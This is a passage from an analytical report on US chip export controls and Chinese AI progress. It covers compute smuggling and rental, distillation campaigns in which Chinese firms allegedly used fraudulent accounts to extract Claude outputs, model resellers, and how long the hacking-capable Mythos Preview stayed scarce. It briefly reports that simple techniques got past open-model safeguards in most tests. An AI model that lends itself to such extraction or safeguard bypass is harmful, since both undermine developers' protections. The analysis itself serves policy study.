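The last row is the same for both baselines. Smuggling and rental raised China's computing power from 1.2 to 2.53 million H100e, a factor of 2.1, and the time saved depends only on that factor and the yearly gain. An analyst can therefore estimate how much leakage shortens the delay without knowing what China would have bought, but needs that baseline to estimate how much delay remains.

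*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper by the research firm Rhodium Group, supports the factor of 2.1. It forecasts that in 2027 the computing power installed in the United States would be 6 times all that is available to Chinese firms under existing conditions, and 12 times if the US government stopped smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. Those three sources would therefore supply half of China's computing power, and losing them would delay China by 7.6 months if the yearly gain is threefold, or 4.6 months if it is sixfold.

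By 2030, the outcome in Rhodium Group's scenarios depends increasingly on how quickly Chinese factories expand production. With strict enforcement, the US advantage grows to 17 times if they expand slowly but falls to 5 times if they expand quickly. If the US government lets Chinese companies rent from large US cloud providers, the advantage falls to 5 times with slow expansion and 3 times with fast expansion. At a sixfold annual gain, the difference between 17 and 3 times amounts to almost a year of delay.

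### A current figure for yearly progress

Results from AI models in 2025 suggest that a unit of training compute becomes more than three times as effective each year. The best public data come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI also lists estimated training compute for some of the models it scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 in January 2025 after about 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations of training. In November, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 after about 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. With almost the same compute, the score rose at a rate of about 7 points a year.

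Converting points into compute also requires knowing how many points a larger training run adds. OpenAI released two models that allow this comparison in the same week of August 2025. GPT-5 scored 10.4 points more than the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and used an estimated 13.5 times as much training compute. At that rate, gaining 7 points a year is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about six each year.

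This is a rough estimate based on four models. Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, and Epoch AI calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. The Chinese models may also have improved partly through distillation, which would make the gain from better methods look too large.

Other comparisons suggest that better methods yield a gain of about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. Two years later, a version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 136.5 with about a sixth of the training compute, so the gain was at least 2.5-fold a year. The high estimate uses Epoch AI's finding that frontier scores have risen 14 points a year since September 2024. If training compute grew 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world's computing capacity, it would account for about 5 of those points. The other 9 would imply a tenfold gain from better methods.

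Sixfold is therefore a better central figure than threefold, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The delay changes proportionally less than the gain. A fourfold increase in the gain, from 2.5 to 10, reduces the time that smuggling and rental save China from 9.8 months to 3.9.

### Comparing the formula with the observed lag

Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag can change quickly. Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 reached a score that a Google model had first achieved less than four months earlier, but DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, still scored lower than OpenAI's o3 had in April.

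Chinese developers might have trailed even without the controls, for lack of money or experience, so the controls may explain only part of the observed lag. Unless China would have led without them, the remaining delay from the controls should be no longer than the lag. The earlier table's estimate of 8.5 months, which combines the 25% baseline with a threefold yearly gain, exceeds the average lag of seven months. This is another reason to prefer a lower baseline, a higher yearly gain or both.

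The formula performs badly when applied to China and the United States, each taken as a whole. As 何 notes, Epoch AI had estimated that the US held about 75% of computing power at the end of 2025, or 16.5 million H100e, which is 6.5 times China's 2.53 million. The formula predicts a lag of about 20 months with a threefold gain and almost 13 months with a sixfold one, both well above the average of seven.

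Comparing individual companies gives more realistic results. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to several Chinese developers, reports that shortages of computing power are holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. If so, and assuming a sixfold gain, a Chinese company with a third of the national total would be about seven months behind OpenAI, and one with a tenth would be 15 months behind. How chips are divided among companies can therefore affect the lag as much as the national total does.

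More recent measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an October 2025 analysis. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the result is relevant to China's lag. But the comparison also includes open models from other countries and leaves out closed Chinese ones, so it does not show that China's lag fell from seven months to four.

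The average gap in scores over the same period was 8 points, or almost seven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. The two measures can differ because the best closed models improve in jumps. When a developer releases a much better model, the gap in points widens at once, but the lag in months grows only as time passes.

Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the best US and Chinese models at only 2.7%, but a gap that small can still represent months of work. On the Epoch index, for example, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% more than o1, which had come out four months earlier. Stanford's figure uses a different scale, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

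Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, also had strong results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts its wins on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself chose and published. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, so it was competitive with one leading US model and clearly behind another.

### What Chinese developers expect to lose

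The restrictions of November 2026 offer a more direct test because they could remove one route at once. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot's six-month interval between major releases could at least double without foreign computing power.

If each release takes a fixed amount of compute and nothing else holds up the work, doubling the interval means losing half the compute. Rental makes up 26% of the national total with King's lower bound and 36% with ChinaTalk's median. Losing those shares would lengthen a six-month interval to only about 8 and 9.5 months, respectively. If Moonshot's interval doubled, it would therefore have to depend more on foreign chips than Chinese companies do on average.

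The effect on Moonshot's lag depends on what it does with the extra time between releases. If each release advances by the same amount as before, the company progresses half as fast and falls another six months behind every year. If each release instead includes a full year of improvements, Moonshot's progress does not slow, but the average age of its newest model rises from three months to six.

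The warning describes a complete loss of access, which the new rule may not cause. If 20% of the lost rental reappeared through other routes, the national total would fall from 2.53 to about 2 million H100e. With a sixfold gain, this would add less than two months to China's delay. The sources are also anonymous, and a company that needs to reassure investors and customers may have reasons to blame its delays on Washington.

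Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, was behind schedule before the new rule could have had much effect. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One source told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation at US companies partly caused the delay. Z.AI had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year. The computing restrictions could delay it further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later, and only that further delay is evidence about computing power.

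Developers can also adapt, as Z.AI did when it released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. Z.AI built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion parameters. If that is accurate, Z.AI can offer some of the ability it expected from GLM-5.5 without finishing the larger training run.

### Where the formula can mislead

A country's total computing power is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800 chip-hours to train its V3 model. China's estimated training pool of 128,000 H100e could supply that many chip-hours in less than a day. But many companies share the pool, and each also needs chips for experiments and failed runs. A cap could stop a company from assembling one large cluster even if it barely reduces the national total. It might also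 halve that total without affecting the best-supplied company.

Training compute is also a poor predictor of ability when comparing models from different developers. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than Grok 3, which xAI released a month later and trained with almost 90 times as much compute. By the formula, a developer with one-ninetieth of the compute should have been two and a half years behind, even with a sixfold yearly gain. Differences in method and spending on the right kind of training can outweigh a large difference in chips.

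Distillation also weakens the link between a developer's own compute and its model's ability. With Kimi K3, for example, it is hard to separate the effect of distillation from the developer's skill. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes allegations that Moonshot extracted capabilities from US models and used restricted Nvidia hardware. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claims, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. If the allegations are true, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence of how far Moonshot could get with its own compute, whereas if they are false, it is evidence that good methods can make up for much of a compute shortage.

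The formula also assumes that the capped buyer's stock of chips stays constant while it catches up. China's stock probably grew about 1.6-fold in 2026. If that growth continued, the delay with the 25% baseline and a sixfold gain would fall from 5.2 months to about four. But US developers are adding chips faster, so China could reach a given level of ability sooner than the formula predicts and still fall further behind the frontier.

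Critics of the controls see DeepSeek's efficient models as proof that a shortage of chips matters little, or even that it forces developers to invent better methods. Supporters reply that US companies can use the same methods on many more chips. DeepSeek-V3 is also weak evidence against the controls because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, fast chips that were at first legal to export. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers understate their computing power, so it multiplied DeepSeek's figure by 1.5.

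The effect on the delay depends largely on whether other developers can copy the improvement. If DeepSeek publishes a method that doubles training efficiency, everyone benefits and US companies keep their advantage in computing power. If it keeps the method secret, the effect is the same as doubling its own chip supply, which would save it about four and a half months, assuming a sixfold yearly gain.

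## Estimating what is gained by training on a restricted model's outputs

A company that cannot buy enough chips can still train on the answers of a model that someone else built with such chips. This practice, called distillation, probably lets a developer reach a given level of ability with several times less compute, though there is little evidence for that estimate. The best-known figures are counts of messages sent to a model, which are a poor measure of how much another model learned from the answers.

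### How a student model learns from a teacher

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. The student's developer collects the teacher's answers to a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks, and discards the bad ones. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. After each prediction, training slightly adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

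In the original technique, from 2015, the student also learned the probability the teacher assigned to every alternative token. Companies that sell access to a model do not reveal those probabilities, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Outsiders can therefore train only on finished text. The most useful text is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer, because it contains the method as well as the result. Several leading developers now hide or summarise these traces.

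A teacher can also grade a student's attempts, write exercises or clean up existing data. Interconnects describes most distillation as routine data processing of this sort.

Training on another model's outputs transfers some abilities much better than others. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

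| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on the harder AIME problems. Its GPQA score is less than 10 points above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Distilled models also tend to recall fewer facts, and Epoch AI warns that developers may tune them to well-known benchmarks, which would make them look more capable than they are.

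Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says general reasoning carries over into other subjects. In the company's own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the training exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic has not published the experiments, so outsiders can't check how large the effect was.

### Why scarce chips make distillation more valuable

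Without a teacher model, a developer has to find good solutions by having its own model attempt each problem many times and training on the successes. Training on a teacher's outputs shifts much of that search to somebody else's chips. The developer also avoids some failed experiments, since it can start from a style of reasoning that already works. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) still use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so the potential compute savings are large.

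A cap on chips raises the value of these savings. A company that has money but cannot buy more hardware can pay for each use of a model instead of committing to a large cluster. Interconnects argues that accessing a banned model is much easier than smuggling and installing tens of thousands of chips. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan described distillation as a way for Chinese developers to improve their models despite limited compute.

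A developer that distils another model still needs chips. The best models now go through a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Generating the model's own attempts uses most of the compute in this stage, and another model's attempts are a poor replacement. A chip cap therefore still limits this stage, which is the one distillation helps least. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes a related argument for export controls, that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

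### The volumes that Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

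In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Uren 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Anthropic's September report gave larger figures and named more companies. The daily averages below assume that "between May and July" means three full months.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
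|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Adding all three disclosures would count some of Alibaba's exchanges twice, because the periods overlap.

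Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a resale service to collect such records, but gave no totals for either. It alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training.

These are one company's allegations about its competitors. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US policy group SCSP, notes that nobody has independently verified the counts in the earlier disclosures. Anthropic can see its own traffic better than anyone else, but it supports export controls and has a commercial interest in the outcome.

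### The US government's advisory and China's replies

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in their September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and say it significantly shortened their schedules and cut their costs.

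The advisory doesn't say by how much, and some of its details are hard to reconcile with release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 cannot have contributed to the original R1. Moonshot's alleged sources include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that it could use without covert access.

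The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late. Anthropic released it in June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. A few weeks might be enough to add some examples near the end of training, but Fable 5 could hardly have shaped the whole model.

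DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it covered the June letter. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said distillation was common in the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. China's Commerce Ministry said the US accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

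Tian is right that developers everywhere use distillation. Anthropic objects to distillation done without permission and through fraudulent accounts. Permission doesn't affect the estimate of the gain, because training on an answer improves a student model by the same amount however its developer obtained the answer.

### From exchanges to tokens

Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so 16 million exchanges would contain 160 to 400 billion tokens. Fine-tuning is the later training that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, had 20 billion tokens, so the exchanges would contain 8 to 20 times as many.

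The same exchanges, at 160 to 400 billion tokens, would amount to about 1% to 2% of the text used in the first and longest stage of R1's training. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so R1's estimated 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and 37 billion active parameters imply roughly 18 trillion tokens. The exchanges could still have a large effect, because a few billion well-chosen tokens can change a model's behaviour a great deal. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion, in 800,000 examples, to train its Qwen students.

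The computation the teacher uses to produce its outputs is also a small part of the saving. Anthropic does not publish Claude's size, but if it uses 200 billion parameters for each token, generating 400 billion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or 4% of R1's training compute. The share of hardware time would be larger, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Even so, most of the benefit must come from the quality of the answers and the experiments they make unnecessary.

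The token estimate could easily be too high, because each new request in a long task usually includes the whole conversation so far. If a task takes 20 exchanges and each adds 1,000 tokens, the exchanges total 210,000 tokens, but only 20,000 of those are new and the rest is repeated text. The student model gains little from training on the same text repeatedly.

Many exchanges also never become training examples. By Anthropic's account, Z.AI used most of its roughly 3 million exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, while Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of theirs to answer their customers' questions. Teacher data can also make a student worse. Interconnects says researchers have seen this many times, and that working out how to use such data is a research problem in itself.

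After a certain point, more exchanges probably add little. Anthropic says significant gains are possible with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. If so, Alibaba's models cannot have gained six or seven times as much from 151 million exchanges as Moonshot's Kimi gained from 23 million. At the other extreme, Interconnects expected the 150,000 exchanges reported for DeepSeek in February to have a negligible effect on its next model. That is less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its Qwen student models.

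### Measuring the gain with matched students

A controlled experiment would start with two identical copies of a model. One copy would train on a teacher model's worked solutions. The other would train on the same problems, using either the correct final answers or its own solutions, checked by a program. Both would then go through the same reinforcement learning. Researchers would test them on tasks written after the data were collected, including tasks in subjects that the training problems did not cover.

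The gain is easiest to use when researchers express it in compute. If the copy without teacher data needs three times as much training compute to reach the same score, distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of three. It is important to include the reinforcement learning stage in the comparison because that stage may shrink or erase an early lead. A student that is 20 points ahead after fine-tuning might finish only three points ahead.

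*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a small experiment that follows the first part of this design. It trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, either on questions and answers alone or on reasoning traces from one of three commercial models.

| Training data | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
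| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The traces added about 50 points on the easier test but only one to five on the harder one. Part of the large gain may come from learning how to present an answer, because the untrained model scored below 1% on school mathematics, which suggests that it often failed to respond in a usable form. The results show that traces from commercial models can teach a small student far more than answers alone, but not how much a model hundreds of times larger would gain or whether the advantage would remain after reinforcement learning.

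Epoch AI drew on several less direct comparisons. Distilling R1 into the Qwen models reduced the compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and more than a hundred on MATH, so a single benchmark can be misleading. Across a wider range of tests, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with one-sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving there. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes compute several times more effective, but probably not ten times.

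Using the same delay formula as for chips, and a sixfold yearly gain from better methods, an analyst can convert such factors into time.

| Compute saved by distillation | Delay avoided |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.6 months |
| 3-fold | 7.4 months |
| 5-fold | 10.8 months |

These estimates are probably too high, because a student's developer has to wait for the teacher's release, collect its answers and train on them. Distillation can help the student's developer catch up faster, but by itself it gives no head start on whatever the teacher's developer builds next.

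It makes more sense to treat distillation as a multiplier on training compute than to add distilled tokens to a count of chips. The multiplier doesn't apply to chips that serve users. ChinaTalk estimated China's training pool at 128,000 H100e. If distillation doubled the effectiveness of all of it, the gain would equal another 128,000 H100e, or about 5% of the 2.5 million that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. Those companies would still lack the chips they need to serve more customers.

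### How much of China's progress it explains

Researchers disagree mainly about how much of a finished model's ability comes from its early fine-tuning and about how easily a developer could replace the teacher model.

Anthropic says recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese AI, citing Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how to copy advanced reasoning. Those papers are good evidence of interest and skill, but they don't measure how much distillation contributed to any commercial model. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* adds that the gains can accumulate, because a better model is a better starting point for developing the next one. Brookings more cautiously suggests,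 as Just Security reports, that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers get close to the frontier with much less compute.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) makes the strongest technical case for a small effect. Beren argues that teacher data mostly help a model get started on a type of problem, and that reinforcement learning produces the large improvements. DeepSeek showed early on that a model can even get started without teacher data, by training a version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone. That version worked, though it was less efficient and somewhat erratic. Beren also argues that American companies get similar data by paying human experts to write out solutions, and that Chinese companies could hire experts at home but use models because they are far cheaper.

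Lambert agrees that distillation contributes a smaller share of final performance as developers do more reinforcement learning. He thinks it helps most when a company enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where its model can't yet solve enough problems to learn from its own attempts. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and expects a successful crackdown to slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

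Both sides have a stake in the question. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models, and Lambert builds open models with similar methods. Their argument is still more specific than the advisory's, because they identify which stage of training benefits. The advisory infers that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but for the reasons given above, this is weak evidence.

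The two views are also more compatible than they sound, because a shortcut can save a developer several months even if the developer could manage without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing the shortcut would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers, which have less data of their own than the big technology companies.

SCSP gives Kimi K3 a score of 158 on Epoch AI's index, against 163 for Claude Fable 5, but notes that such data cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese developers' own advances. ByteDance might offer a better comparison. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress. If staff obeyed, ByteDance's models show what a Chinese company can do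 without distilling rival models. But ByteDance also has far more money and user data than Moonshot or Z.AI, so comparing their models would not isolate the effect of distillation.

### Country bans and the resale market

Most people who want a blocked model simply want to use it. OpenAI does not offer direct access from China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic refuses customers in China as well as Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Resellers sell access to people these rules exclude. Uren, summarising a ChinaTalk investigation, lists students, professors, programmers and hobbyists among their customers. Chinese companies that want training data can buy access in the same market, or buy resellers' records of other customers' conversations.

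Chinese users pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price for Claude, although a ban would normally push the unofficial price above the official one, as it did for smuggled chips. Resellers can afford this because they divide subscriptions among several customers, use free trial credits and sell conversation records. Some also charge for a leading model but supply a cheaper one. The low price is therefore a poor measure of how easy it is to get the real model.

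Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested whether resellers supply the models they advertise. They found 17 resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They then requested eight models from each of three popular resellers and compared the style of the replies with that of known models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed this identity check. When the researchers tested the method on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, so false alarms would explain about one of the 11 failures.

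Not every failure means the customer received something worse. Six of the eight models came from OpenAI or Google, and they account for 18 of the 24 combinations and seven of the failures. In four of those seven, the replies resembled those of a different model from the same company, sometimes a larger or newer one. In the other three, they resembled those of a much weaker open-weight model, and in two of those the customer had paid for GPT-5.

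Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the check at all three services, but it answered 84% of medical examination questions correctly through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Their failure rate does not apply directly to Anthropic's figures, because they did not test Claude and because those figures count requests that reached Anthropic's own servers.

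The study matters more for estimates based on resellers' sales. In three of these 18 combinations, access sold as an American model was to a weak substitute. If the same share of all such access, a sixth, were to weak substitutes, an analyst should count only five-sixths of it as leakage. Three services are too few to establish a general rate, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

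### What countermeasures achieve

The volume Anthropic detected grew roughly twelvefold between its February and September disclosures, despite bans on individual accounts. Alibaba quickly resumed through other accounts after Anthropic closed nearly 5,000. The volume might have grown faster without enforcement, but no public data show whether it would have.

Protecting the content of the answers appears to work better. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning before customers see it. *The Distillation Game* found that student models learn less from summaries than from full traces, but still learn a meaningful amount. Anthropic says that Z.AI gave up trying to distil the cyber abilities of Claude Fable 5 after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.AI then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff considered their safeguards weaker.

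The best sign that countermeasures slow developers down also comes from Z.AI. A source told The Business Times that stronger safeguards were partly responsible for GLM-5.5's delay, but did not say how many weeks they added.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies share information about suspicious customers and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Sharing information would help against buyers who spread their requests across several suppliers. Altered answers could waste a distiller's training compute, but a company that mistakes an honest customer for a distiller would give that customer worse answers without saying so.

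Penalties on the companies themselves might deter them more than closing their accounts does. Uren considers penalties more promising, especially for Alibaba, whose shares are listed in New York, but doubts that Washington will risk the wider trade relationship. In June 2026 the US government held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist.

Even if the strongest models were perfectly protected, developers could still train on the outputs of others. Lambert reports that developers of open models have struggled to benefit from the most capable teachers, and that a smaller teacher often works better. If that is also true for Chinese developers, they could replace much of what they now take from Claude with the outputs of open-weight models.

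## Estimating how long a restricted model stays scarce

A model released only to chosen customers stays scarce until everyone else can get an equally capable one. A rival may sell public access to such a model, or a developer may publish the weights of one. An analyst should estimate a date for each event, because they may happen months apart and a developer can't take back weights once it has published them.

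To estimate how long a restricted model stays scarce, the analyst names the ability that justified the restriction, chooses a test of it, records the restricted model's score, and finds the first public model and the first open-weight model to match that score.

### Naming the ability and choosing a test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company limited access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing because of the model's hacking ability. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the project as a programme for a few major technology companies.

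Hacking ability covers both finding weaknesses in software and turning a known weakness into a working attack (an exploit). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a clear jump only in exploit development. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure that skill, into one score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

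The evidence on finding weaknesses is mixed. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. In curl, which is heavily checked free software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security company AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws may therefore hardly have been scarce.

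The test must also be hard enough to separate the best models. CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, no longer does this well because Mythos Preview and others score close to the maximum. Epoch AI could distinguish these models only after researchers released harder tests of exploit development.

Even the model's name can be ambiguous. Some early evaluations used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but Glasswing partners received a much stronger version. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the stronger version completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

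### When other models matched Mythos Preview

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public | 16 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | 63 |
| About 28 August | Z.AI publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 143 |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

GPT-5.5 would have ended the scarcity after 16 days if the standard were the preliminary version of Mythos Preview, but it fell short of the version that partners received. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of trend, which means it had the ability expected of a model in late July. Mythos Preview was at the level expected in early November, about three and a half months further ahead.

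Claude Fable 5 belongs to the same class of model as Mythos, but its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. Customers therefore gained most of its general ability, but not necessarily its hacking ability. Whether its release counts as matching Mythos depends on how well the safeguards hold. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple attempts to bypass the safeguards failed, but they work for Anthropic and tested their own company's models.

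Public access can also be withdrawn. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a June 2026 US order that required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. An analyst who had recorded a public release as the end of scarcity would have had to revise the estimate.

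In June, OpenAI offered a stronger rival, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It outperformed Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their best models for security work. A second restricted model therefore helps an organisation that one company rejects and the other accepts, but not anyone whom both would reject.

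The first serious open-weight candidate was GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained it specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, above Claude Fable 5, though CyberGym leaves too little room at the top to distinguish strong models well. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived", citing GLM-5.3 as their example. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

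Epoch AI's data make it less certain that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the end of August gives February, before Mythos Preview existed. Counting back from mid-October, when Epoch AI published the figure, gives March or April, which would make GLM-5.3 close to a match.

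Kimi K3.1 Pro is the safer choice for a model that matches Mythos Preview. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones, and described Kimi as the first open-weight model at this level. Neither model completed the hardest range. Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview, so a model comparable to Mythos 5 should at least match Mythos Preview.

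Open-weight models therefore took between 143 and 211 days, or about five to seven months, to match Mythos Preview's exploit-writing ability. The evidence better supports the later date.

### How far open-weight models trail

An analyst can forecast when a restricted model will stop being scarce from the usual lag between closed and open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index of general ability. The lag for an open-weight model is the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

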